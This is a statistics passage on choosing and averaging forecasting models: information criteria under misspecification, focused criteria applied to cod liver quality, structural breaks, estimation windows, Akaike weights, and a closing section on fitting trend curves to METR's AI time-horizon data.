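
### Results on 170 economic series

Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, with forecasts starting in 1979. Some models used only a series' own past, while others could also use up to five factors extracted from the whole dataset. The table shows the average mean squared error, relative to that of iterated forecasts from the series' own past with a ten-year estimation window.

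| Method | 3 months, 10-year window | 24 months, 10-year window | 3 months, 20-year window | 24 months, 20-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, iterated, AIC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| Factors, iterated, AIC | 0.977 | 1.069 | 0.974 | 1.117 |
| Factors, direct, AIC | 0.985 | 1.252 | 0.949 | 1.134 |
| Factors, direct, AIC with straight-line correction | 0.984 | 1.204 | 0.947 | 1.103 |
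| Factors, direct, AIC with Newey–West correction | 0.981 | 1.259 | 0.948 | 1.141 |

The straight-line correction hardly mattered at three months, where there is little overlap, but reduced the error by 3–4% at 24 months. The Newey–West correction did not help at 24 months, perhaps because it uses only the first five or six lags of the correlation. With the 20-year window, putting the correlation into the likelihood improved the direct factor forecasts by 1–2% at every horizon. For models using only a series' own past, none of these changes helped consistently.

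Choosing between iterated and direct forecasts often mattered more than the correction, and the better choice depended on the series. For the 35 series on prices, wages and money, iterated factor forecasts were badly biased. At 24 months with the 20-year window, their squared bias alone was 1.24 times the benchmark's mean squared error, compared with 0.25 for direct forecasts. For the other 135 series, iterated forecasts had the smaller squared bias, at 0.14 compared with 0.22 for direct forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that a model must be quite badly misspecified before direct forecasts do better.

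### A criterion for misspecified models

The corrected penalties still assume that the model is right. Hsu and colleagues drop this assumption in their misspecification-resistant information criterion (MRIC). They start from a formula for the expected squared error of a direct forecast:

expected squared error ≈ error variance + L/n

The error variance is what would remain at horizon h if the forecaster knew the model's best coefficients. It includes the effect of anything the model omits. L measures sampling variability, the extra error from having to estimate the coefficients. For one driver x, measured from its mean, with h-step errors e,

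L = [E(xₜ²eₜ²) + 2 × (sum over s from 1 to h − 1 of E(xₜxₜ₊ₛeₜeₜ₊ₛ))]/E(xₜ²)

The first term allows for larger errors when the driver is far from its average, as in the earlier temperature example, where one coefficient had to count as three. The sum allows for overlap. With several drivers, the averages become matrices and L is a trace. L equals the number of coefficients times the noise variance if the model is correct, h is 1, and the noise has constant variance.

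Hsu and colleagues were surprised that the formula also holds for misspecified models. The errors in such models are generally correlated with earlier values of the drivers, which adds a term to the expected squared error, but parts of the calculation cancel, leaving L unchanged.

The criterion estimates both parts from the data:

MRIC = mean squared h-step residual + (C/n) × estimated L

The forecaster chooses C, which must grow with n according to two conditions:

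- **C/n must approach zero.** The penalty then eventually becomes negligible compared with any real difference in error variance, so a model with a worse fit cannot keep winning because its coefficients are easier to estimate.
- **C/√n must grow without limit.** Chance differences between the mean squared residuals of two models are usually of the order of 1/√n. The penalty has to exceed them if it is to separate two models whose true error variances are equal.

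For example, C could be n^0.6, which is about 16 for 100 observations and 251 for 10,000. If the tied models are nested, so that one contains all the terms of the other, chance differences are of order 1/n. C then only has to grow without limit, so log n is enough.

### Equal fit but different forecasts

Two misspecified models can have the same error variance and the same number of parameters, yet differ in L. Suppose the value of a series ten months ahead is the sum of a slow driver, an erratic driver and noise, all independent with variance 1. The slow driver's autocorrelation is 0.9 at a lag of one month and decays geometrically, while the erratic driver has no autocorrelation. The noise has autocorrelation that falls linearly with the lag because the forecast periods overlap. One model uses only the slow driver and the other uses only the erratic driver, so both are misspecified.

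| | Slow driver only | Erratic driver only |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1 | 1 |
| Error variance | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sampling variability, L | 8.28 | 2.00 |
| Expected squared error, n = 100 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Error variance + (C/n) × L, with C = 16 | 3.32 | 2.32 |

The slow driver's coefficient is harder to estimate because the driver and the noise both stay above or below average for long stretches, so 100 months contain far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence about it. AIC and BIC penalize both models equally, so the choice between them depends on chance differences in fit.

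With 100 observations, the gap between the two mean squared residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while L/n differs by only 0.06. Setting C to 16 raises the penalty difference to 1.0, and MRIC would then pick the better model roughly 90% of the time if L were known exactly.

The gain here is only 3% of the squared error, and a large C can make forecasts worse when the models are not tied. With C at 16 and 100 observations, a model whose L is higher by 1 must have an error variance at least 0.16 lower to be selected, although a reduction of 0.01 would be enough for it to forecast better. The theory also allows a wide choice of C, since multiplying it by any constant still satisfies both conditions. In a short series, this choice could easily determine which model is selected.

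Hsu and colleagues prove that, as n grows, MRIC selects the model with the smallest L among those with the smallest error variance, whether or not any candidate is the true model. They call this property efficiency, but it is stricter than AIC's efficiency because it requires breaking ties correctly. The best model may differ between horizons, so the forecaster calculates MRIC separately for each. Forecasters with different lists of drivers can also use MRIC to compare their selected models.

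Huang, Ing and Yu (2023), in *Negative Moment Bounds for Sample Autocovariance Matrices of Stationary Processes*, extend the proof to autoregressions whose noise variance changes over time, as is common in financial data. They point out that selection is difficult when models tie for the lowest error variance. If one model has a lower error variance than all the others, comparing mean squared residuals is enough to find it in a long series.

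### Shrinking a vector autoregression for each horizon

With a vector autoregression, the forecaster may also need to shrink the coefficients, because there are so many of them. A common method pulls the model towards a simple prior forecast, such as no change in each variable. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2026), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, propose a prediction criterion (PC) that chooses the number of lags, the amount of shrinkage and whether to iterate, all for one horizon at a time:

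PC = n × mean squared h-step error + 2 × covariance term

With several variables, the forecaster decides how much weight to give the errors in each. The covariance term measures how closely the candidate's estimated coefficients follow those of the most flexible model, a direct regression with the maximum number of lags and no shrinkage. If the forecaster shrinks the coefficients all the way to the prior, they no longer depend on the sample and the penalty is zero. For an ordinary one-step regression, the penalty is equivalent to AIC's.

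MRIC's theory holds the misspecification fixed as the series grows, so any bias eventually outweighs the estimation variance. González-Casasús and Schorfheide instead let the misspecification shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps bias and variance similar in size, as they often are in a real sample. Under this assumption, however, PC's estimate of the forecast error is correct on average but remains noisy no matter how long the series is.

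In simulations with seven variables and 250 observations, PC chose direct forecasts more often when the vector autoregression was more misspecified. For forecasts six steps ahead, it chose them in 13% of samples when the vector autoregression was correct, 59% when it was moderately misspecified and 78% when the misspecification was stronger.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide also compared PC with the usual Bayesian approach, which selects one model by its marginal likelihood, the quantity that BIC approximates, and iterates it to every horizon. Under misspecification, PC had the lower error in 13 of the 24 cases, but in none of the six with 20 variables and a horizon of two. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that PC leads to substantially lower errors under misspecification. Without misspecification, the marginal likelihood did better in all 12 cases, usually by a modest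 amount. PC is therefore most useful when the forecaster has reason to doubt the model and needs forecasts several steps ahead.

A second criterion, IRFC, does the same for impulse responses. When González-Casasús and Schorfheide applied both criteria to 1,000 sets of seven US economic series, IRFC generally selected less shrinkage than PC. They advise against using a forecasting criterion to choose a model for estimating impulse responses.

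### The focused information criterion

Forecasters may care about a specific quantity as well as a specific horizon. A fishery manager, for example, may want to know the probability that stocks will fall below some level, or how much they have changed since 1980. Gerda Claeskens and Nils Hjort introduced the focused information criterion (FIC) in 2003 for such cases. The forecaster chooses the quantity of interest, called the focus. FIC then estimates the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) of each model's estimate of the focus and selects the model with the lowest error.

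Bias is harder to estimate, because the true value is unknown. One approach is to compare each model with a wide model, flexible enough to have little bias. Suppose the wide model's forecast has a standard error of 0.6, a smaller model's has 0.3, and the forecasts differ by 0.8. The squared difference is 0.64, but part of that is due to chance. In a large sample, the variance of the difference is about 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, and subtracting it leaves an estimated squared bias of 0.37. The smaller model's estimated mean squared error is then 0.37 + 0.09 = 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the wide model, so FIC selects the wide model. If the forecasts had differed by only 0.4, the estimated squared bias would have been set to zero and FIC would have selected the smaller model.

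This calculation favors the wide model if the squared difference is more than twice its variance. When the wide model has only one extra parameter, this condition is the same as AIC's requirement of a t-statistic above about 1.4, whatever the focus. The focus starts to matter with two or more extra parameters, because some may affect the answer much more than others.

Claeskens, Cunen and Hjort (2019), two of whom devised the focused information criterion, say in *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* that focused criteria typically give more precise final estimates when the question is precise. Dæhlen, Hjort and Hobæk Haff (2023), in *Accurate bias estimation with applications to focused model selection*, point out that it is difficult to estimate the squared bias accurately enough. The variance of an estimate is usually of the order of 1/n, so the error in the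 estimated squared bias must be smaller than that, or it will outweigh the variance in the comparison.

### The quality of cod livers

The liver series from Hermansen and colleagues shows how much the choice of focus can matter. On the full 154 years, AIC narrowly favoured two lags over one, while BIC favoured one. Adding a third, fourth and fifth lag barely improved the fit, so AIC rose by 1.5, 2.0 and 1.9, close to the full penalty of 2 per lag.

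Hermansen and colleagues applied the focused information criterion (FIC) to eight models, with one to four lags and with or without a straight-line trend, for forecasts 1, 3 and 10 years beyond 2012. One year ahead, all eight gave nearly the same forecast and had similar estimated errors. Ten years ahead, FIC favoured models with a trend, although AIC and BIC both left it out. A small slope hardly changes next year's forecast, but its effect is ten times as large after ten years.

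They then added four outside drivers: winter sea temperature, average fish length, mortality and food supply. They measured food supply as the amount of capelin, which cod eat, relative to the amount of spawning cod. The capelin data begin in 1980, so only 33 complete years were available.

| Focus | AIC | BIC | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver quality next year | Mortality and food, two lags | Food, two lags | No drivers, no lags |
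| Liver quality in ten years | Same | Same | Food, no lags |
| Change from 1980 to 2000 | Same | Same | Mortality and food, two lags |
| Chance that the next two years are both below average | Same | Same | All drivers except temperature, no lags |

AIC and BIC differ on whether to include mortality, as their thresholds would suggest. In the regression with all four drivers, the t-statistics are about 2.5 for food supply and 1.7 for mortality. With 33 observations, a driver needs a t-statistic of about 1.4 to be kept under AIC and 1.9 under BIC. AICc would require 1.7 or 1.8, so the case for mortality is weak. Fish length has a correlation of 0.51 with liver quality but adds little once the other drivers are in the model.

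The model FIC selects for ten years ahead is plausible, since food supply could affect average liver quality for a long time. But to use it, the forecaster would also have to predict the food supply.

The model chosen for next year is harder to accept because it leaves out even the latest value of the series. On the full 154 years, leaving out the lags raised AIC by 132 points. Hermansen and colleagues explain that when several models have similar estimated errors, FIC often selects the simplest. With only 33 years of data, the estimated errors are probably too uncertain to show that the lags are useless.

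The choice of model can change the forecast considerably. After Hermansen and colleagues corrected some doubtful recent measurements, the estimated chance that liver quality would be below average in both 2013 and 2014 was 22% with the model selected by FIC, 25% with AIC's and 12% with BIC's. The data end before the forecast period, so we cannot tell from these forecasts which criterion chose best.

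## Drivers with unknown future values and changing effects

The model that FIC selected for ten-year forecasts of cod liver quality requires the food supply ten years from now as an input, which nobody knows. Many regressions on outside drivers have this problem. Their scores measure how well the drivers explain the series when the drivers' values are known, so a driver can look far more useful than it will be in a forecast. The scores also assume that each driver's effect stays the same from the first observation through the forecast period.

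### Information the forecaster will not have

Suppose a series equals a driver's value in the same period plus noise, and that the driver and the noise are independent and each have variance 1. The driver follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5, so each value is half the previous one plus a random shock.

A forecast that leaves out the driver has an error variance of 2.00. Knowing the driver's next value would reduce the variance to 1.00. In practice, the forecaster knows only the driver's latest value and predicts that the next value will be half of it. This prediction has an error variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the forecast's total error variance is 1.00 + 0.75 = 1.75.

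The table shows how AIC changes, apart from chance, when a forecaster with 100 observations adds the driver at different lags.

| Driver's value used | Error variance | Change in AIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 |
| Same period | 1.00 | −67 |
| One period earlier | 1.75 | −11 |
| Two periods earlier | 1.94 | −1 |
| Three periods earlier | 1.98 | +1 |

The improvement of 67 points is 100 × log(2.00/1.00) minus the penalty of 2. It correctly reflects a driver that halves the error variance, but a forecaster working one period ahead can reduce the variance by only an eighth, which gives the improvement of 11 points. Three periods ahead, the driver no longer reduces the error variance enough to offset its penalty. The series' own previous value carries some of the same information, and using it instead of the driver would reduce the error variance to 1.88.

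The same-period score can rank drivers in the wrong order. Suppose demand depends on an unpredictable driver with an effect of 1 and on public holidays with an effect of 0.5, both per standard deviation, plus noise of variance 1. The residual variance is 1.25 in a regression on the unpredictable driver alone and 2.00 in a regression on holidays alone. With 100 observations, the AIC is 47 points lower for the unpredictable driver. But holiday dates are known years ahead, so a forecast based on holidays has an error variance of 2.00, while a forecast based on the unpredictable driver has an error variance of 2.25, the same as using neither.

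The textbook section *5.6 Forecasting with regression* distinguishes ex ante forecasts, which use only the information available at the time, from ex post forecasts, which use values of the drivers that arrive later. When a regression relates a series to its drivers in the same period, its information criterion score is a guide to its ex post forecasts.

### Lagged drivers, driver forecasts and scenarios

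The simplest remedy is to include only values that will be known when the forecast is made. A forecast one quarter ahead requires lagging each driver by at least one quarter, or by two if the statistics office takes a quarter to publish it. Trends, holidays and prices fixed by contract need no lag. AIC and BIC then measure only the gain from data the forecaster will have.

Another option is to keep the same-period regression and forecast the driver separately. This helps only if the driver's forecasts have a smaller mean squared error than its variance, which is the error from always predicting its average. In the example, the driver's variance is 1. The autoregression's forecasts of the driver have a mean squared error of 0.75, so they help. A no-change forecast has an error of exactly 1, so it doesn't. If the driver's autoregressive coefficient were 0.2, a no-change forecast would have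 an error of 1.6, and the resulting forecast of the series would be worse than one that ignored the driver (2.6 against 2.0). *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (2017) recommends omitting drivers that can only be forecast badly. It also suggests first checking that the regression, given the drivers' actual values, forecasts better than an ARIMA model of the series alone.

If someone already forecasts the driver, the forecaster can use a record of those forecasts in place of the actual values. Uniejewski's electricity price models did this with forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. If the published forecasts capture three-quarters of the driver's variance in the example, a regression on them has an error variance of 1.25 and improves AIC by 45 points, which again reflects the usable gain. The record must contain the forecasts as they stood at the time, because later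 revisions include information that was not yet available.

In a scenario, the forecaster assumes a future path for the driver, such as an unusually cold winter, and works out what the series would do. The same-period score suits this purpose because the scenario supplies the driver's value. Treating a scenario as an ordinary forecast, however, understates the uncertainty. In the example, a 95% interval that takes the driver's predicted value as certain extends 1.96 either side of the forecast, but the error has a standard deviation of 1.32, so the interval would contain the outcome only 86% of the time.

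Scenario forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. *Evaluating conditional forecasts from vector autoregressions* points out that their errors depend both on the model and on how good the assumed path was. The paper therefore tests the model using the values the drivers actually took.

### Relationships that have ended

A structural break is a lasting change in a model's parameters. Suppose a driver with variance 1 had an effect of 1 for the first 60 of 100 observations and has had none since, and the noise has variance 1. A regression on all 100 observations estimates an average effect of about 0.6. Including the driver lowers the residual variance from 1.60 to 1.24, which improves AIC by 23 points and BIC by 21. But including the driver now makes forecasts worse, because multiplying it by 0.6 instead of zero adds 0.36 to the expected squared error.

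A driver can also matter when its average effect is zero. If its effect is 1 for the first half of the series and −1 for the second half, AIC and BIC will usually drop it, although using its current effect would halve the error variance.

A forecaster who knows when the break happened can add a driver that equals the original one after the break and zero before it. In the example of the effect that ended, this reduces the residual variance to 1.00. The extra coefficient counts as one ordinary parameter, and AIC improves by a further 20 points. Knowledge of the subject sometimes supplies the date. In the cod liver series, for example, Hermansen and colleagues found that the year-to-year variation fell around 1955, when trawling became the main way of catching fish in Norway.

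### What a break date costs

More often, the forecaster searches for the break date that fits best. For a small jump in a long series, using the best-fitting date instead of the true one improves −2 log-likelihood by 3 on average on the data used for fitting, and worsens it by 3 on new data. For an ordinary parameter, both figures are 1. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) therefore derives a penalty of 6 for each break date at which the fitted relationship jumps. The proof assumes that breaks are small enough to leave some doubt about whether they happened, which is reasonable for most real series.

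*The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) explains that the data cannot identify the date of a break if none occurred. In a long series without a break, searching the middle 70% for a jump in the mean still improves AIC about a third of the time if the date counts as one parameter, as with a useless threshold. This falls to about 7% if the date counts as three.

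Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, propose counting each date as three coefficients in BIC and Hannan–Quinn as well. For a regression with m coefficients and B breaks, where all the coefficients change at each break, the count is

(B + 1) × m + 3B

In a model with an intercept and one driver, fitted to 120 observations, a break adds 5 to the coefficient count and 23.9 to BIC's penalty. If the break date counted as one coefficient, the break would add only 14.4 to the penalty.

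In *Structural Break Inference using Information Criteria* (2013), Hall and colleagues tested criteria that count each break date as one coefficient or as three, using models with drivers that the series itself may influence. They generated 2,000 samples for each of many cases and allowed up to five breaks. In stable samples of 120 independent observations, Hannan–Quinn found false breaks 13–15% of the time when a date counted as one coefficient and less than 1% of the time when it counted as three. AIC found three or more false breaks in most samples when a date counted as one. When a date counted as three, AIC still found at least one false break in about 18% of samples in the most favourable case.

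Autocorrelated errors made false breaks much more common, because a run of high or low errors resembles a shift in the mean. When consecutive errors had a correlation of 0.5, BIC found false breaks in more than 40% of samples with the smaller count and less than 7% with the larger. Hannan–Quinn found them in 83% and 32%. A forecaster should therefore deal with autocorrelation before searching for breaks.

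The larger count also has a drawback, since BIC often missed both breaks when the relationship changed and later changed back. The simulations measured how often each criterion found the right number of breaks, not how well the resulting models forecast. Every segment had to contain at least 10% of the sample, so with 120 observations the search could not find a break in the last 11, where missing one harms a forecast most.

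Other penalties depend on where the breaks are. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) notes that the modified BIC of Zhang and Siegmund penalises breaks less if they are close together than if they are evenly spread. This could be a problem for a forecaster, because two breaks close together may mark only a few unusual observations.

The penalty also depends on how many coefficients are allowed to change. If only one of a regression's ten coefficients changes, allowing all ten to change adds 13 to the count and, with 120 observations, 62 to BIC's penalty. Allowing only that one to change adds 4 to the count and 19 to the penalty. In *Partial Structural Break Identification*, Han and Taamouti (2016) extend the criteria to cases where only some coefficients change, and report that their method consistently outperforms other well-known methods.

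Another method, step-indicator saturation, creates a candidate driver for every possible date that switches between zero and one at that date, then uses an automatic search to choose among them. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) use it in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* to study shifts in the level around which a series settles. The search needs a strict threshold. If 100 useless steps were each tested separately, AIC's significance level of about 16% would let in about 16, while a level of 0.1% would let in one on average in every ten series.

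### Choosing the estimation window

After a break, the forecaster has to decide how much old data to use. Data from before the break make the estimates steadier but pull them towards a relationship that no longer holds. Suppose that a driver's effect changed by d, and that there are n₁ observations from before the break and n₂ from after it. With noise and driver variances of 1, the expected squared error in the estimated effect is

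- all the data: (d × n₁/n)² + 1/n
- only the data after the break: 1/n₂

Using all the data is better if the change d satisfies d² < 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the break. With 60 observations before and 40 after, this means a change of less than about 0.2. Because 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ is the variance of the difference between the two periods' estimates, the rule is to ignore a break if its expected t-statistic is below 1, the same break-even point as for adding a driver.

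The best window may include a few observations from before the break. If the effect changed by 0.5 and there have been ten observations since, using only those ten gives an expected squared error of 0.100. Adding the three observations before them lowers the error to 0.090, while adding the 90 before them raises it to 0.21. The gain from using the best window is small here, and the forecaster would have to know the size and date of the change to find that window.

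A forecaster cannot use AIC or BIC to compare a model fitted to the last 40 observations with the same model fitted to all 100, because the scores are calculated from different data. The forecaster can instead fit a single regression and a two-segment regression to all 100 observations, with a penalty for the break in the second, and compare their scores. Another option is to compare the forecasts from the 40-observation and 100-observation fits over the same later periods.

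Many forecasters use a moving window of fixed length, which drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. A shorter window recovers from a break sooner but gives noisier estimates. In Pesaran and colleagues' study of 170 US series, neither a 10-year nor a 20-year window was always better.

### Forecasts that adapt after a break

If the break is very recent, there may be too few observations to fit a new model, whatever estimation window is used. *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) shows that knowing the drivers' future values may not help either. In one of its simulations, each value of the series was half the previous value plus a driver with a mean of 5 and noise with variance 1, so the series fluctuated around 10. Raising the coefficient on the previous value from 0.5 to 0.75 then moved the level towards 20.

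After the driver's coefficient changed, the old model's forecasts failed badly, even though the model included the right driver and had its future values. Omitting the driver made little difference. When the driver had a mean of zero, the same change did not shift the series' level, and the forecasts stayed within their expected range.

Hendry and Mizon mention several ways to adapt, including re-estimating the model on a moving window, correcting its intercept, and forecasting no change from the latest value. Their example compares the average one-period-ahead errors of the old model and a no-change forecast.

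| Period after the break | Old model | No change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Fifth | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Neither method anticipates the break, but the no-change forecast recovers from it because it starts from the new data. It also adds noise. If the series is pure noise with variance 1 around a fixed mean, a no-change forecast doubles the expected squared error from 1 to 2, as unnecessary differencing does. It is therefore more accurate only after a shift of more than one standard deviation.

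A forecaster who is unsure whether the mean has shifted can adjust the forecast by half of the latest error. The expected squared error is then 1.25 if there was no shift. After a shift of one standard deviation it is 1.5, compared with 2 for either the old mean or a no-change forecast.

Hendry and Mizon also ask when it is worth forecasting a driver whose own mean has shifted. If the model's other parameters have not changed, including the driver reduces the average error only if its forecasts are, on average, closer to the new mean than the old mean is. If the driver's mean has not shifted, forecasting it does not reduce the average error, but it can still reduce the error variance, as in the first example, where the variance fell from 2.00 to 1.75.

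### How strictly to select drivers when breaks may occur

In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) examined whether it is safer to use fewer drivers when they may shift without warning. They considered when a forecaster should add a second driver to a regression. With no breaks, they found the usual break-even point, where adding the driver improves the forecast if its expected t-statistic is above about 1, whatever the correlation between the drivers.

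Castle and colleagues then shifted the second driver's mean by four standard deviations, either in the forecast period or in the last observation before it. The next table shows their results for 50 observations. Each figure is the expected squared error divided by that of a model that always includes the second driver. "Select" means keeping the second driver if it is significant at the 16% level, which is roughly AIC's rule.

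| Shift, and value used for the drivers | Omit, t = 0 | Select, t = 0 | Omit, t = 2 | Select, t = 2 | Omit, t = 4 | Select, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, actual value | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Forecast period, actual value | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 5.58 | 1.02 |
| Forecast period, past mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecast period, latest value | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
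| Last observation, past mean | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Last observation, latest value | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 2.08 | 1.01 |

When t is 1, omitting the driver changes the error by no more than about 2% in any row, so the break-even point barely moves. A shift mainly increases the error caused by a wrong choice. If the forecaster knows that the driver has jumped, omitting a driver with a t of 4 makes the error more than five times as large. Including a useless driver also adds more error than usual, because the jump multiplies the error in its coefficient.

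If the forecaster uses the drivers' past means as their future values and the shift comes in the forecast period, the choice of model makes no difference because all the models miss the shift equally. A regression evaluated at the drivers' average values predicts the average of the series.

These calculations concern a single doubtful driver. With many useless candidates, a 16% significance level keeps more of them than a stricter level would, and each can shift. In the simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, loose selection was better when only relevant drivers shifted. But when only irrelevant drivers shifted, including any of them made forecasts worse, and an autoregression on the series' own past was almost always better.

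In an earlier version of the paper, presented at the Bank of England, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) simulated 100 observations and 15 candidate drivers. Eight of the drivers affected the series, with expected t-statistics from 0.5 to 4. The table shows the mean squared error of forecasts one period ahead, after selection at the 16% significance level, when the means of the eight relevant drivers shifted by four standard deviations.

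| Value used for the drivers | No shift | First period of the shift | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual future value | 1.40 | 2.22 | 2.45 |
| Past mean | 1.64 | 17.54 | 41.28 |
| Latest value, adjusted for the latest change | 2.30 | 18.96 | 3.46 |

By the second period, the choice of method for forecasting the drivers changes the error by a factor of twelve. Selecting at the 5% level instead of 16% changes it much less, from 3.46 to 3.91 with the adaptive forecasts. However, the adaptive forecasts raise the error by 40% when nothing has shifted.

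When only the seven irrelevant drivers shifted and the forecaster knew their future values, the stricter level gave a smaller error in the second period, 1.61 compared with 1.84. Castle and colleagues recommend a level between 10% and 16% for a forecaster who does not know what kind of break to expect. Their simulations with 15 candidates supported about 10%, which corresponds to a penalty of 2.7 per parameter. For 100 observations, that is closer to AIC's penalty of 2 than to BIC's 4.6.

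## When scores nearly tie: averaging, and the case of AI progress

Whatever penalty a forecaster uses, two or three models often score within a point or two of one another, and a few more observations could change their ranking. This hardly matters if the models give similar forecasts. If the forecasts differ, the forecaster can average them, giving more weight to the models with better scores.

### Akaike weights

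Let Δ be a model's AIC minus the lowest AIC in the candidate set. The model's Akaike weight is

weight = exp(−Δ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the models)

For three models with differences of 0, 1 and 4, the calculation is:

| Δ | exp(−Δ/2) | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.08 |

Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that models within 2 points of the best have substantial support, those 4 to 7 points behind have considerably less, and those more than 10 points behind have almost none.

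AIC does not assume that any candidate is true, so the weight of 0.57 is not the probability that the first model is true. The weights also depend on which models the forecaster includes. If the forecaster adds a fourth model that is nearly a copy of the first, the two together receive 73% of the weight, compared with 57% for the first alone, although the data have not changed.

Akaike weights don't rule out a useless parameter, however long the series is. In large samples, a model with one useless extra parameter gets at least 27% of the weight against the same model without it, and about 38% on average.

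Replacing AIC with BIC in the formula gives BIC weights, which are Geyer's approximate model probabilities. The minimum weight for a useless parameter is then 1/(1 + √n), which is 9% for 100 observations and 1% for 10,000. BIC weights therefore tend to concentrate on a single model as the series grows.

In the 40-observation electricity example, the model with the three drivers gets 62% of the weight under AIC, 22% under AICc and 11% under BIC. The choice of criterion matters at least as much for averaging as for selection.

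### Averaging compared with choosing

Averaging helps most when the evidence is unclear. For the single doubtful driver in the earlier example of Yang's theorem, the table shows the added squared error, multiplied by n, at different values of the driver's expected t-statistic.

| Method | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always omit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| Always include | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
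| Select by AIC | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Average with Akaike weights | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.46 | 1.19 |

Averaging has a smaller error than selection when a driver is useless or weak, because a small change in the data no longer adds the driver or drops it entirely. When the driver is strong, averaging is slightly worse because the model without the driver still gets some weight.

Bruce Hansen proposed in 2007 to choose the weights by minimising an estimate of the averaged forecast's own error. His method, Mallows averaging, picks the weights that minimise

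SSE of the averaged fit + 2 × noise variance × weighted average number of coefficients

In the electricity example, SSE is 40.0 without the three drivers and 33.6 with them, and the noise variance estimated from the larger model is 1.05. The smaller model scores 50.5 and the larger one 50.4. An average with 51% of the weight on the larger model scores 48.9, lower than either. Hansen proved that in large samples, for nested regressions with independent errors of constant variance, this averaging method does about as well as the best weights on a fixed grid.

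Stephan Kolassa tested Akaike weights on exponential smoothing in 2011, using series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions. Averages weighted by AIC, AICc or BIC gave more accurate forecasts and better prediction intervals than the single model with the lowest score. Simpler combinations that ignored the scores were about as good as the weighted ones overall, but sometimes did worse than the single selected model. Granger and Jeon's equally weighted average had also beaten selection by AIC or BIC.

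Later results also favour combining. In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. That same year, Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and colleagues proposed choosing the weights that give the best combined predictions of left-out observations, a method called stacking. It handles nearly identical models better, because adding a second copy of a model does not improve the combined prediction.

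### AI progress as a forecasting problem

Near ties have large consequences in forecasts of AI systems' capability. Computing power, algorithms, data and training methods all affect capability, but the record is only a few years long.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the time human experts need. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025.

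A regression on the drivers would be hard to fit because they have mostly grown together and developers keep many of the figures secret. A table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives training compute for only 15 of the 33 systems it lists that METR has tested. Most forecasters therefore fit a curve to the release dates alone, which assumes that the drivers' combined effect will keep following the same path.

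The series also contains measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The shape of the trend depends on the scale too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of an apparent change in the pace of progress may therefore come from using human time as the measure.

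### Four curves and one milestone

The 2026 post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data, each describing how AI ability rises with release date. A statistical model relates ability and task difficulty to the chance of success. The milestone is a 50% horizon of 125 years of human work.

| Curve for ability | Mean date for one month | Mean date for 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
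|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

If ability grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, here doubling about every 4.3 months. The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either length.

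The four curves' scores, which are summed log probabilities of left-out results, differ by at most about 6 points. Multiplying by 2 puts the differences on AIC's scale, where a gap of 12 would normally be decisive. The post still treats the curves as fitting equally well. The sum covers many task results, so chance alone can produce a gap of several points, and all four curves give almost equally accurate probabilities.

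This kind of score is also a weak test of a trend. When one task result is left out, the same system's other results still show how capable it is, so the curve contributes little to the prediction. To find out which curve extrapolates best, a forecaster has to leave out all the later systems and predict their results from the earlier ones.

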